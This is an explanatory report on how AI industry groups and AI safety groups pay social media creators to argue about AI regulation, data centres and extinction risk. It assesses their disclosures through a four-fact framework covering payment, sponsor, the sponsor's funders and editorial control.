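# Disclosure of Paid Creator Advocacy in AI Policy Disputes

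## What does it mean to pay a creator to argue about AI policy?

Paid creator advocacy is content about a public question by a creator who has received money, or something else of value, from a party with a stake in that question. A creator, or influencer, is a person who publishes to followers on social platforms such as TikTok, YouTube or Instagram and can earn money from it. Companies have long paid creators to recommend products, and American political groups have spent millions of dollars on creators over the past few elections. Both sides of the dispute over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence now use the practice too. Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to the industry's largest political fund, has paid creators to make its case, and ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, has sponsored creators' videos.

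A paid argument can still be sound. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) point out in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* that payment and a creator's genuine belief often coexist. The problem is that viewers may mistake a commissioned message for an unprompted opinion, and they cannot allow for the sponsor's interest if they do not know about it.

### Why sponsors want creators

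The Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), a survey of 1,092 American adults and 1,009 teenagers, found that 57% of people aged 13 and over get at least some news and information from creators, including 81% of those aged 13 to 17. Fortune (2026) reported from the same project that 43% of adults and 57% of teenagers turn to creators at least sometimes on national issues.

The Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a much lower figure, 21% of adults and 38% of those under 30. The two surveys are compatible because Pew asked who gets news from such people "regularly", and it counted only individuals with a large following who often post about news or about political or social issues. About one in five adults regularly gets news from creators, and many more come across it occasionally.

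Creators offer a personal bond with followers as well as reach. Among people who regularly get news from creators, 49% told Pew that a feeling of authenticity was a major reason. Tech Policy Press describes the bond as parasocial, meaning that followers feel close to someone who does not know them. Pew also found that 69% of this audience mostly happen to come across the news rather than look for it. A creator's video about AI law can therefore reach people who would never open an article on the subject, and they hear the argument from someone they like.

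Payment puts that authenticity in doubt. Half of the people who get news from creators told the Media Insight Project that openness about sponsored content is very important to them, while 10% said the same about a creator's follower count. Linzer and colleagues cite a July 2026 Rainey Center survey in which 48% of respondents said campaigns should not be allowed to pay creators to promote candidates, even with disclosure. People may object less to paid posts about policy. Still, a sponsor has an evident reason to prefer that creators not mention the payment.

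### Sponsors, intermediaries and political funds

The sponsor is the organisation that commissions or funds the content. It is distinct from its donors, who may have interests that the sponsor's name does not suggest. The sponsor often works with the creator through an intermediary, such as a marketing agency, a talent firm or a fellowship programme.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit that works on digital rights, has mapped this industry, and Linzer and colleagues presented the map in October 2026. It connects political actors, government actors, creators, intermediaries, platforms and audiences, and sorts the connections into financial incentives, power and access, and rules. Ordinary viewers are least likely to know about the intermediaries. Linzer and colleagues describe new organisations that specialise in recruiting and deploying political creators for super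 PACs, parties and businesses, alongside marketing firms and talent agencies that do the same work as a sideline. The CADE Project's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging*, a summary of an earlier study from the center, adds that intermediaries help clients target particular communities and sometimes coordinate the messaging, largely out of public sight. In *Building the Infrastructure Behind the Political Creator Economy*, one such firm says that it keeps its creators active all year with a newsletter and webinars. It has also begun selling subscriptions to its creator database to advocacy organisations and Democratic campaigns, which lets sponsors find creators without already knowing any.

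The map includes platforms as a source of income because many pay creators directly for popular content. These earnings do not count as paid creator advocacy as long as they do not depend on what the creator argues.

In the United States, a super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must report its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. A dark-money group is a politically active organisation, usually a nonprofit, that need not make its donors public. Many are "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which may not make the election of candidates their primary activity. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, people usually take this to mean that less than half of a group's spending may go towards electing candidates.

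Because of that limit, it matters whether a message is express advocacy or issue advocacy. Express advocacy urges a vote for or against a candidate, as in "Vote for Smith, who will stand up to the AI companies." Issue advocacy argues for a policy without urging such a vote, as in "Tell Congress to pass a national AI standard." A creator can do either, but a video about how to govern AI that mentions no candidate is issue advocacy.

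### Following one dollar

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit has no duty to publish its donors' names, so someone who made a fortune from AI, or someone who fears it, can give to one without being publicly identified. A donor to a super PAC, by contrast, is named in a filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that keeps the records of federal campaign money. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, describes how Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, routes money through Build American AI, a nonprofit that can pay for issue advertisements and creator campaigns without naming its donors. The filings show who gave to the super PAC, but not who else gave to the nonprofit or whose money paid for which video.

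The nonprofit now hires an agency. Koltai (2026) explains in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that a 501(c)(4) need not disclose its disbursements or its donors, so the hiring leaves little public trace. The Miami Herald's *Political money is flowing to influencers. But from whom?*, a New York Times story from May 2026, gives this as one reason some agencies that specialise in political creators scarcely appear in FEC records. Campaigns and super PACs must report what they spend, but the entries can be vague. Semafor found little beyond lines for consulting or digital services. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes an FEC complaint in which the Campaign Legal Center, a campaign-finance watchdog, alleges that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network routed payments through shell companies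 to conceal how they spent their money.

The agency keeps a share of the dollar, say thirty cents, and offers the rest to creators. Viewers now can't see the terms of the deal either, including the price, the instructions and the list of everyone else who received them. The list may matter most, because a viewer who hears five creators make the same point in one week will probably count five opinions when all five worked from the same brief. Linzer and colleagues compare hiring groups of creators to make a topic seem popular with the coordinated campaigns that platforms ban when foreign governments run them.

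Creators may not know exactly who is behind an offer. Jessica Reed Kraus, who has 1.2 million followers on Instagram, labeled a political post "#PaidPartnership" in March 2026 and deleted it within hours. She told The New York Times that someone had urged her by text to take it down. She first declined to say who had paid her, and later said she could not remember who had approached her or how much she had received. A creator who deals only with an agency may not know who the sponsor is or who its donors are.

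Without a label, viewers can't tell that a creator was paid. Carlos Eduardo Espina, who has 14.5 million followers on TikTok, endorsed Tom Steyer for governor of California in April 2026 while Steyer's campaign was paying him $100,000. Espina had mentioned in one earlier video that the campaign had hired him as a consultant, but he did not mention the arrangement in several dozen later posts supporting Steyer. Espina says the campaign paid him for advice, not for posts. Reporters could check this because campaigns must report their spending, and the records showed a fee for "strategic advice and campaign surrogacy". If a nonprofit had paid the same amount for posts about AI regulation, there might have been no record to check.

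### How the form of payment affects control

The simplest arrangement is a flat fee per post, and prices vary widely. Dominick McGee, a right-wing creator known as Dom Lucre, lists a price of $15,000 for a post on X that opens with "BREAKING" or "DEVELOPING". In *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, Bensinger and Thompson (2026) identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. They report that similar campaigns in 2026 included one for tighter regulation of AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the firms that run such campaigns work on the theory that hundreds of nearly identical posts are more likely to produce a viral hit than one expensive post from a star.

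A flat fee buys a specified item, so the sponsor can write the brief, ask for a draft and withhold payment if it dislikes the result. "You get talking points you can seamlessly weave into your own content," Kraus said of the offers she receives. In a video that drew nearly 3 million views, one of the $30 creators appeared as "Drew", a young man near Dallas who could hardly pay for groceries. Whoever invented the persona, viewers were judging the testimony of a fictional person. The creator was from Utah, and he later posted that all of it was paid for and that he did not live in Texas.

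A sponsored segment is a short passage, often about a minute, in a longer video that the creator otherwise makes independently. The sponsor normally has a say over only the segment, and the audience can tell where it begins and ends. That boundary protects viewers well when a video about volcanoes includes a message about AI, but less well when the whole video is about AI, because the creator then has a reason not to contradict the sponsor in the rest of the video.

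A sponsor that awards a grant or fellowship chooses a person instead of a post. The money may support months of work, and the agreement may leave every editorial decision to the creator. The sponsor can still influence the content by picking people who already agree with it, and the hope of renewal can sway recipients. Monthly retainers, such as the $1,000 a month that Steyer's campaign offered for favourable content, also make creators depend on continued funding, and they bring the closer supervision that comes with a flat fee.

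With a per-click fee, the creator earns money for each viewer who follows a link, for example to a petition. The sponsor can let the creator choose the wording, because the creator earns more from whichever message gets the most people to click. In an argument about AI, that could well be the most alarming message, whether it is about lost jobs, Chinese competition or human extinction.

The size of a payment is a poor guide to how much control the sponsor has. A creator paid little for a single post may have to follow a script, while a generous fellowship may leave its holder free to attack the funder. Control depends mainly on whether the contract lets the sponsor approve the content before publication and whether it lets the creator criticise the sponsor or even name it.

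### The four facts

A disclosure can reveal four facts: that money was paid, who the sponsor is, who funds the sponsor, and what control the sponsor had over the content. Here is an invented post, the caption to a video by a woman who usually reviews kitchen equipment:

> #ad My brother runs a bakery and uses AI to plan his orders. Fifty states with fifty sets of AI rules would bury him in paperwork. Congress should pass ONE national standard. Tell your representative today!

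The "#ad" discloses only that someone paid for the video. A viewer might guess that the sponsor was a company that makes software for bakeries. In the invented case, the sponsor was a nonprofit called Neighbors for Clear Rules, which got most of its money from investors in AI companies. Its agency wrote the sentence about fifty states and approved the final cut. Adding the nonprofit's name to the caption would help only a little, because the name doesn't reveal the investors. The same problem would arise if the politics were reversed. The baker's sister could argue for strong state laws on behalf of a nonprofit funded mainly by an AI company with a different strategy, or by a philanthropist who fears an AI catastrophe.

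No single party is sure to know all four facts. The creator knows of the payment and has seen the contract, but may know the sponsor only as an agency's client. The full list of donors may exist only in the sponsor's records.

### The policies in dispute and the money behind each side

One of the main disputes is whether federal law should override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, super PACs backed by figures at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules. Their main opponent, Public First Action, resists federal efforts to quash those rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026). Another dispute concerns exports of the advanced chips that AI systems need, and a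 third, rules for frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, wants more government action on both. It supports tighter export controls, compulsory testing and independent evaluation of models that pose catastrophic risks, civil penalties, and some means for governments to slow or block a dangerous release.

The industry is therefore divided, and so is its political money. Leading the Future, which opposes regulation it believes would constrain innovation, started in August 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million by April 2026. Koltai used federal filings to trace $125 million to OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

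Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that funds three super PACs of its own. It says it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so more than $60 million must have come from other donors. The group doesn't have to name those donors unless they gave directly to one of its super PACs. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. The Nation (2026) calls Public First Action a "dark money" group, and it fits the definition above, as does Build American AI on the other side.

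Anthropic let both gifts fund public education and policy work but barred their use to influence any candidate's election. Reuters had reported in February that the first gift would back candidates who favour regulation, so for a time even readers who knew the donor and the amount were wrong about the purpose. The restriction allows issue advocacy, which would include most creator videos about AI policy, although Anthropic's announcement does not mention creators. It also limits election spending less than it may seem to, because a group that can cover its educational work with one donor's money can spend more of its other money on elections.

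Two published totals combine the two sides. In July, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) put the fundraising of the two biggest AI political groups at more than $200 million, based on the groups' own figures. In September, the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The center treats this as one industry's bid for influence, which is partly right, since Anthropic also sells AI and has a commercial interest in the rules. But a combined total is a misleading measure of support for any particular policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing a single candidate,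 Alex Bores of New York.

Some money lies outside both networks. Meta is putting $65 million into state-level super PACs, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit aligned with the Trump White House, has pledged $100 million. The safety side has older philanthropic backing. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, that donors including Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin have given more than $1 billion to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Her figure includes research as well as advocacy and is not comparable with a super PAC's budget for one election.

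None of these sums shows how much either side has paid creators. Koltai found that the candidate advertisements bought with the election money often do not mention AI, so that money is also not a good guide to who is arguing about AI in public.

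## How have AI industry groups paid creators?

Build American AI's creator campaign is the best documented on the industry side because the agency that ran it tried to recruit a journalist. The group started in October 2025 as an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, the nonprofit planned to spend eight figures on issue advertising by the following spring to promote one set of federal AI rules in place of separate state laws. The plan Axios described did not include creators.

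Build American AI began by collecting names. By March 2026 it was presenting more than 500,000 people as grassroots advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, or about a dollar a name. Many of the people on the list appear to be real, but it is hard to tell what they support. Some ads urged Congress to act immediately and others backed a national standard, but the group never detailed what that standard should contain. The ads also asked viewers to help the American industry "beat China", a theme the group soon paid creators to promote.

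### SM4's offer

The agency, an influencer marketing firm called SM4, invited the journalist Taylor Lorenz to join the campaign, and Lorenz described the offer in Wired on 1 May 2026. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar approaches. Lorenz also quoted an SM4 employee and the brief that Build American AI gave to creators. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group that opposes the industry, reprints some of the main passages. The sponsor's own instructions are therefore on record, whereas many claims about paid posts rest on how closely the posts resemble one another.

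Creators in the campaign first praised American AI in general terms. Agencies then began offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China and, in the SM4 employee's words, "why beating China is so important". The employee said the aim was to subtly shift public debate so that Americans would see China's progress in AI as a danger to their own safety and well-being.

The sample wording turns this policy argument into a personal story. It begins, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". The speaker then worries that China could get the family's personal data and take American jobs, and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!" Creators may have been free to rewrite the sample, and the worry might be sincere, since many people are uneasy about Chinese AI without being paid. But "I just learned" is a claim about the speaker's own life, and viewers could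 not tell from the word "ad" on the video that the sponsor had written it.

Build American AI began with what its brief called "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators, then sought left-leaning political commentators, business and technology leaders, and men who post about lifestyle. Followers of these creators would hardly have expected to hear from an industry group. There is nothing improper in an advertiser choosing its audience, but this choice makes the sponsor's name more informative. As Axios noted when the group launched, the industry's demand for federal rules in place of state ones matches President Trump's position. A left-leaning viewer might judge the message differently after learning who paid for it.

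### What the posts revealed

Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, explained in an Instagram video in early April how AI helps her stay organised. She said AI was changing everything and that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Around the same time, Uche Madson, a motherhood influencer in Virginia, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important for innovation and jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the sponsor, Build American AI. Melissa Strahle also labelled a post as an advertisement without naming the sponsor.

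Each of the three posts therefore scores one out of four, because it disclosed only that someone had paid. The posts did not name the sponsor, so viewers could not look into who funded it, and they did not disclose how much control the sponsor had over the content. The brief shows that Build American AI suggested wording for the China videos, but not that the group or SM4 approved what these three creators posted. The $5,000 price comes from the later offer, so it does not show what they earned.

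Like the "#ad" on the invented bakery post, Linke's label could have led viewers to suspect that the sponsor was a software company. Build American AI sells no software and had a reason to pay only for the sentence about building AI in the United States.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* looked at posts from more than 80 X accounts that had probably been paid to promote articles, some of which favoured Nvidia's chip sales to China. It found one post that carried an ad label and mentioned Build American AI. That post scores two if the mention made clear that the group was paying. The creators could easily have named the sponsor in April, but they may have chosen not to, or SM4 or its client may have preferred that they leave the name out. Whether American law required them to include it depends on how consumer-protection and election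 rules treat issue advocacy.

### Who answered for the campaign

Linke and Madson did not reply to Wired, and a Republican operative answered for Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project held the operative's party affiliation against the campaign, which was aimed at the left. The affiliation proves little, because *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to Build American AI, reports that a Republican operative runs the group jointly with someone from Democratic circles. The Tech Oversight Project also called the posts "undisclosed influencer ads". That description is too strong, because the posts carried an advertising label that disclosed the payment, although the creators did not name the sponsor.

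The Tech Oversight Project's headline describes the network as funded by OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz did give money, but the links to OpenAI and Palantir are through individual donors, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. OpenAI's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, told reporters "That's not OpenAI", according to the project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. Sacha Haworth, who directs the project, replied that a super PAC conceived by OpenAI's strategist and launched by its president could hardly be acting independently of the company. If that account of its origins is right, Lehane's denial may be accurate about whose money the super PAC received but still understate the company's connection to it.

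None of this shows whose money paid the creators. Transformer found federal records showing that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. The sign-up ads alone had cost about that much by early March, so the money for the creator campaign must have come from later transfers from the super PAC or from undisclosed donors.

### From China to data centres

By the end of August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million and had taken up a new subject, data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group would spend millions of dollars defending their construction, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and expanding as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027. The group also announced another super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates who share its aims. Leading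 the Future had already spent more than $28 million on congressional races through its affiliates, according to Sludge's *AI money floods state fights over data centers* (2026).

Build American AI's official message was moderate. It said that construction must benefit communities first, and it praised the approach of Texas governor Greg Abbott, who wants companies to pay for the infrastructure they use. Its social media posts were blunter. One began "Data centers are not evil," and others blamed the opposition partly on foreign adversaries. According to one post, networks aligned with China had helped fuel campaigns that stalled $23.6 billion of AI infrastructure in 14 states. Ecarma traces that claim to a dubious report about one fringe organisation's protests in California.

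Foreign influence is a poor explanation for opposition this widespread. Inside Climate News' *The Data Center Industry’s PR Blitz Is Backfiring* cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 American adults, in which 61% opposed new data centres in their area in the summer of 2026, up 12 percentage points since late winter.

Build American AI said the money would go to advertising, grassroots engagement, research, press coverage and public education. Several of those categories could include paying creators, but the announcement did not mention creators. The evidence that data-centre campaigns have tried to hire them comes from other sources.

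### Recruiting near the building site

In June 2026 Xomad, a Californian marketing firm, emailed creators in New Mexico about a "PAID social media opportunity" to promote a development that it said would bring 4,000 construction jobs, up to 1,500 long-term jobs and $600 million in tax revenue. The email didn't name the development, but Source NM's *Firm behind New Mexico Medicaid campaign recruits influencers to promote Project Jupiter* (2026) identified it as Project Jupiter from a slide presentation prepared for the creators. Project Jupiter is a data centre in Doña Ana County whose developers and tenants include OpenAI and Oracle.

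According to the slides, creators should discuss the project's benefits, build trust by saying that its fuel and water systems would not affect the surrounding community, and help increase the number of positive comments on its website. They also had to submit their content for review. No such control is documented for Linke and Madson. The work was scheduled to run from 17 to 30 June, while the state was taking public comments on the project's air-quality permit. That timing made the material advocacy on a pending government decision, although it reads like publicity for a local employer.

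Several creators turned the money down, some of them publicly. Adrian Martin recognised the talking points from anonymous mailers supporting the permit. Rebekah Apodaca was willing to consider the offer until a question on the application form mentioned a data centre. Becky Wood, whose Instagram account has nearly 40,000 followers, announced that she had refused "a big chunk" of money and warned that any New Mexico creator who posted about the project in the coming weeks had sold out. Their accounts and the slides prove that Xomad made the offer, but they do not show whether anyone accepted it or who had hired Xomad. Neither the firm nor the companies behind the project answered Source NM's questions. Xomad already had local contacts from an award-winning campaign to get New Mexicans to re-enrol in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

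The mailers that Martin remembered came from Elevate New Mexico, a corporation registered in Virginia. The state sued it in April. The New Mexico State Ethics Commission's *State Ethics Commission files lawsuit against Elevate New Mexico* (2026) described an extensive, unregistered and undisclosed advertising campaign to get the permits approved. Elevate New Mexico settled in August and agreed to register the campaign and disclose its finances, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Group that urged New Mexicans to support Project Jupiter discloses finances*. The shared talking points suggest that the mailers and Xomad's pitch had a common source, though both could have copied the developers' publicity.

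Oracle filed its own spending report, which shows that it paid $3.44 million to promote Project Jupiter, all of it to the political consulting firm BrabenderCox, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle discloses $3.44 million in spending promoting Project Jupiter* (2026). The public cannot tell from this total whether BrabenderCox paid any creators.

Recruiters in Wisconsin were more guarded. In *Manufactured consent*, Kertscher (2026) interviewed Charles Rathmann, a software analyst approached in September by Scott Becher, an old university friend who is a public relations consultant and former Republican legislative aide. According to Rathmann, Becher asked whether he would take money to post in favour of the $15 billion data centre that OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage are building in Port Washington. A successful applicant would get $100 for attending a meeting, but Becher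 would not say how much posting the job involved or what it paid. Rathmann refused, partly because the posts would carry no label. He thought the organisers wanted ordinary users hoping to make a few dollars, which would make this scheme more like the $30 posts about the cost of living than SM4's $5,000 videos.

Creators had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could apply. Kertscher saw a document that required them to keep the document itself, the survey and all emails about the project confidential. Under those terms, creators could still label a post "ad", but they couldn't show their instructions to a reporter, as creators in New Mexico had done. Such instructions are usually the best evidence of who controlled the content.

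Vantage declined an interview but said in a statement about its advertising that it discloses any partnerships in line with advertising guidelines and that creators keep editorial control. Rathmann's account does not necessarily contradict this, because Becher may have been working for someone else. Becher did not reply to Kertscher. Rathmann is the only source for the claim that the posts would go unlabelled, and Kertscher did not identify any post that resulted from the scheme.

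In the Florida case, there are posts but no known offer of payment. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* collects seven posts from February 2026 in which five conservative accounts attacked House Bill 1007, a state bill to regulate large data centres. The posts appeared within 27 hours of each other, the last on the night before a committee vote. All seven warned of higher taxes, costs or energy bills. Three tagged both the speaker of the Florida House and the White House, and two ended with the same pair of emojis. Four of the accounts had earlier promoted films or causes linked to Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative creators.

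Johnston suspects that Influenceable organised the posts and names the chipmaker Nvidia as a possible funder, but accepts that the same people might work with other firms or join a coordinated campaign without pay. Political allies often share talking points, so without a contract, an invitation or a payment record, the case remains a suspected one. The posts had little visible effect on the committee, which passed the bill by 24 votes to 1.

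Companies and trade groups also promote data centres through ordinary advertising, which can hide the sponsor even though viewers know they are seeing an ad. Inside Climate News found that a group called North Carolina Connects ran ads on television, radio and social media without revealing that the Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, was behind it. The coalition has formed similar groups in Ohio, Virginia and Texas. It says North Carolina Connects represents "stakeholders from the data center ecosystem", including the coalition itself. Meta has also advertised its data centres. According to Futurism's *Chip's Challenge*, marketing analysts told The New York Times that Meta was probably trying to reach lawmakers as well as residents.

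### Payments to promote products

AI companies pay creators much larger sums to recommend their tools. Google and Microsoft have paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). The range came from one unnamed person familiar with the deals, as the website Aftermath points out, so it is best read as a rough guide to the top of the market. The sponsored videos usually show an AI product being used in everyday work. Anthropic has also paid creators, including Megan Lieu, a former data scientist with about 400,000 followers, who promoted its programming tool Claude Code.

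These payments should not count toward any total for policy advocacy. A creator who shows how to write a spreadsheet formula with a chatbot is not arguing about state AI laws. Sponsors also treat disclosure differently. "These brands really want their customers to know we are associated with AI," Lieu told CNBC. A company selling a tool has to name it, so viewers normally learn who the sponsor is even if the disclosure label is poor. A group trying to change a law gains no comparable benefit from being named.

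Creators can lose subscribers for such openness. When Stevie Sells promoted Veo, Google's video generator, one commenter wrote "AI is lame, unsubscribed." Other creators refuse AI deals at any price, including one who told CNBC that he could not support something that would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. That objection is to AI itself and resembles the reasons Wood gave for refusing to promote Project Jupiter, whereas Rathmann objected to the missing label.

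A contract to promote a product can still matter in a policy dispute. Suppose a creator earns $500,000 from Microsoft for videos about its software and a month later, without being asked or paid, posts an opinion on whether Congress should override state AI laws. Even if Microsoft never saw the post, the creator has taken money from a company with a stake in the question and may hope for another contract. Someone who saw only the post about Congress would not learn this from a label on the software videos.

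## How have AI safety groups paid creators?

AI safety groups, which warn that advanced AI could cause disasters, including human extinction, turned to creators because few people watched the groups' own videos. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that everything on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator had brought the group 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow had brought 1.8 million. SciShow's regular audience would have watched almost any episode, though. The newspaper gives no price for either deal, so the cost per view is unknown.

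Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that creators are now a big part of how people get information. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems can evade human control, came to think that the field had plenty of research but too few people to explain it. For a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks that risk last among its worries about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships.

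An opponent could reply that people have weighed the risks and care more about their jobs. Either way, the groups want to change the public's priorities, and some also want to change the law. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. ControlAI therefore has a stake in the policy debate even though it has no product to sell.

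The groups mostly approach science educators and people who already post about AI. They have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on TikTok about using AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not report that the hosts or Goetze accepted money.

### The SciShow episode

Hank Green, an author and one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, hosted the SciShow episode "We've Lost Control of AI" in late 2025. The fullest criticism of it was *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, December 2025), an essay by a blogger who thinks talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from the harm AI already does.

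In the episode, Green cited a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. The statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the essay, Green read the sentence almost word for word but dropped "extinction". The video's description left the word out too and encouraged viewers to sign up for ControlAI's tools for political action. The ControlAI page it linked to used "extinction" three times, once in the first sentence.

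The blogger guesses that SciShow left the word out either because it wanted viewers worried enough to click but not so worried that they asked questions, or because Green was embarrassed. The second guess fits better with what Green has since said about his own views: "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". ControlAI plainly did not want to hide the word, so the omission may be a sign that SciShow kept some control over its script. It still misled viewers, who heard that eminent people had signed a milder sentence than the one they signed.

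Viewers could find out who had paid. The blogger names ControlAI as the video's financier, and the description of a critical video, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, also refers to "the sponsor, Control AI". Neither the essay nor that description accuses SciShow of concealing the deal or explains how SciShow announced it, so it isn't clear whether Green named the sponsor aloud, or when. The episode probably scores two on the four facts, for the payment and the sponsor.

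The essay's main complaint about the sponsorship concerns control. The whole episode, not just a sponsored segment, was about ControlAI's cause, and the blogger concludes that "The video itself is the advertisement." The complaint about the format is fair, since viewers who hear that a group sponsored an episode may well assume it paid only for a segment. But there is no public record of whether ControlAI proposed the topic or approved the script, so the blogger's conclusion about control goes further than the evidence.

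Some other criticisms are about accuracy. The critical video disputes the episode's comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and says that SciShow played down existing problems such as disinformation. The essay contends that the Nobel laureates Green mentioned had signed a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but Green was right. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed the extinction statement in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes the following year.

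The most serious allegation is that ControlAI secretly serves the AI companies. Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs and says ControlAI approached him about working together, told viewers that the group seemed to be acting "as a propaganda arm of the AI industry." The blogger agrees, arguing that ControlAI lobbies for a licensing system that would eliminate free, openly available models and leave the market to OpenAI and Anthropic. Strict rules could have that effect, but ControlAI also wants to ban the most ambitious systems those companies might build, which an industry front would be unlikely to want. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies, although he sees "a real risk" that many of them are too close to those companies. The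 blogger could not find out who funds ControlAI. A public list of donors would help settle the argument, and without one, viewers lack the third of the four facts.

In the statement that contained his remark about AI killing us, Green responded that he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, whose guests included Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of the companies' hype, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. "I take all of these points of view seriously," he wrote. That is a reasonable defence of his work as a whole, but someone who watched only the SciShow episode saw only the view that a sponsor had paid for. The published parts of his statement do not mention the missing word.

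### The Future of Life Institute's grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, gives creators grants through what it calls a digital media accelerator. It launched the programme in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to its head of communications, Ben Cumming. The application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. That would pay for 20 TikTok videos a month at the $5,000 per video that SM4 offered on behalf of Build American AI, although FLI's grants generally support longer work.

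The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invites creators who already have a following to apply to its *Digital Media Accelerator*. It might fund, for example, a series of YouTube explainers, a TikTok account for daily AI news, or a short series about jobs on an existing education channel. FLI especially wants creators who will cover AI safety regularly. Since September 2026 it has prioritized three topics, the first being the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to turn towards "a more pro-human path". A creator who doubts that the industry is racing to replace people would have trouble writing a strong application on that topic, so FLI has little need to edit scripts.

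FLI requires every successful applicant to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". A creator who follows this rule will tell viewers about both the payment and the sponsor, which scores two. The three lifestyle creators who posted for Build American AI scored one. But this compares a written rule with actual posts, and the rule doesn't show what the audiences of FLI's 30 projects saw. The rule also lets creators decide what is appropriate, including whether each video needs its own notice. It doesn't require them to mention FLI's donors or any influence FLI had over the work.

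### The Frame Fellowship

About a dozen creators finished the eight-week Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, in spring 2026. They included former climate activists and someone who had recently switched from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books. During the programme, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation and videos about catastrophe counted equally towards this quota.

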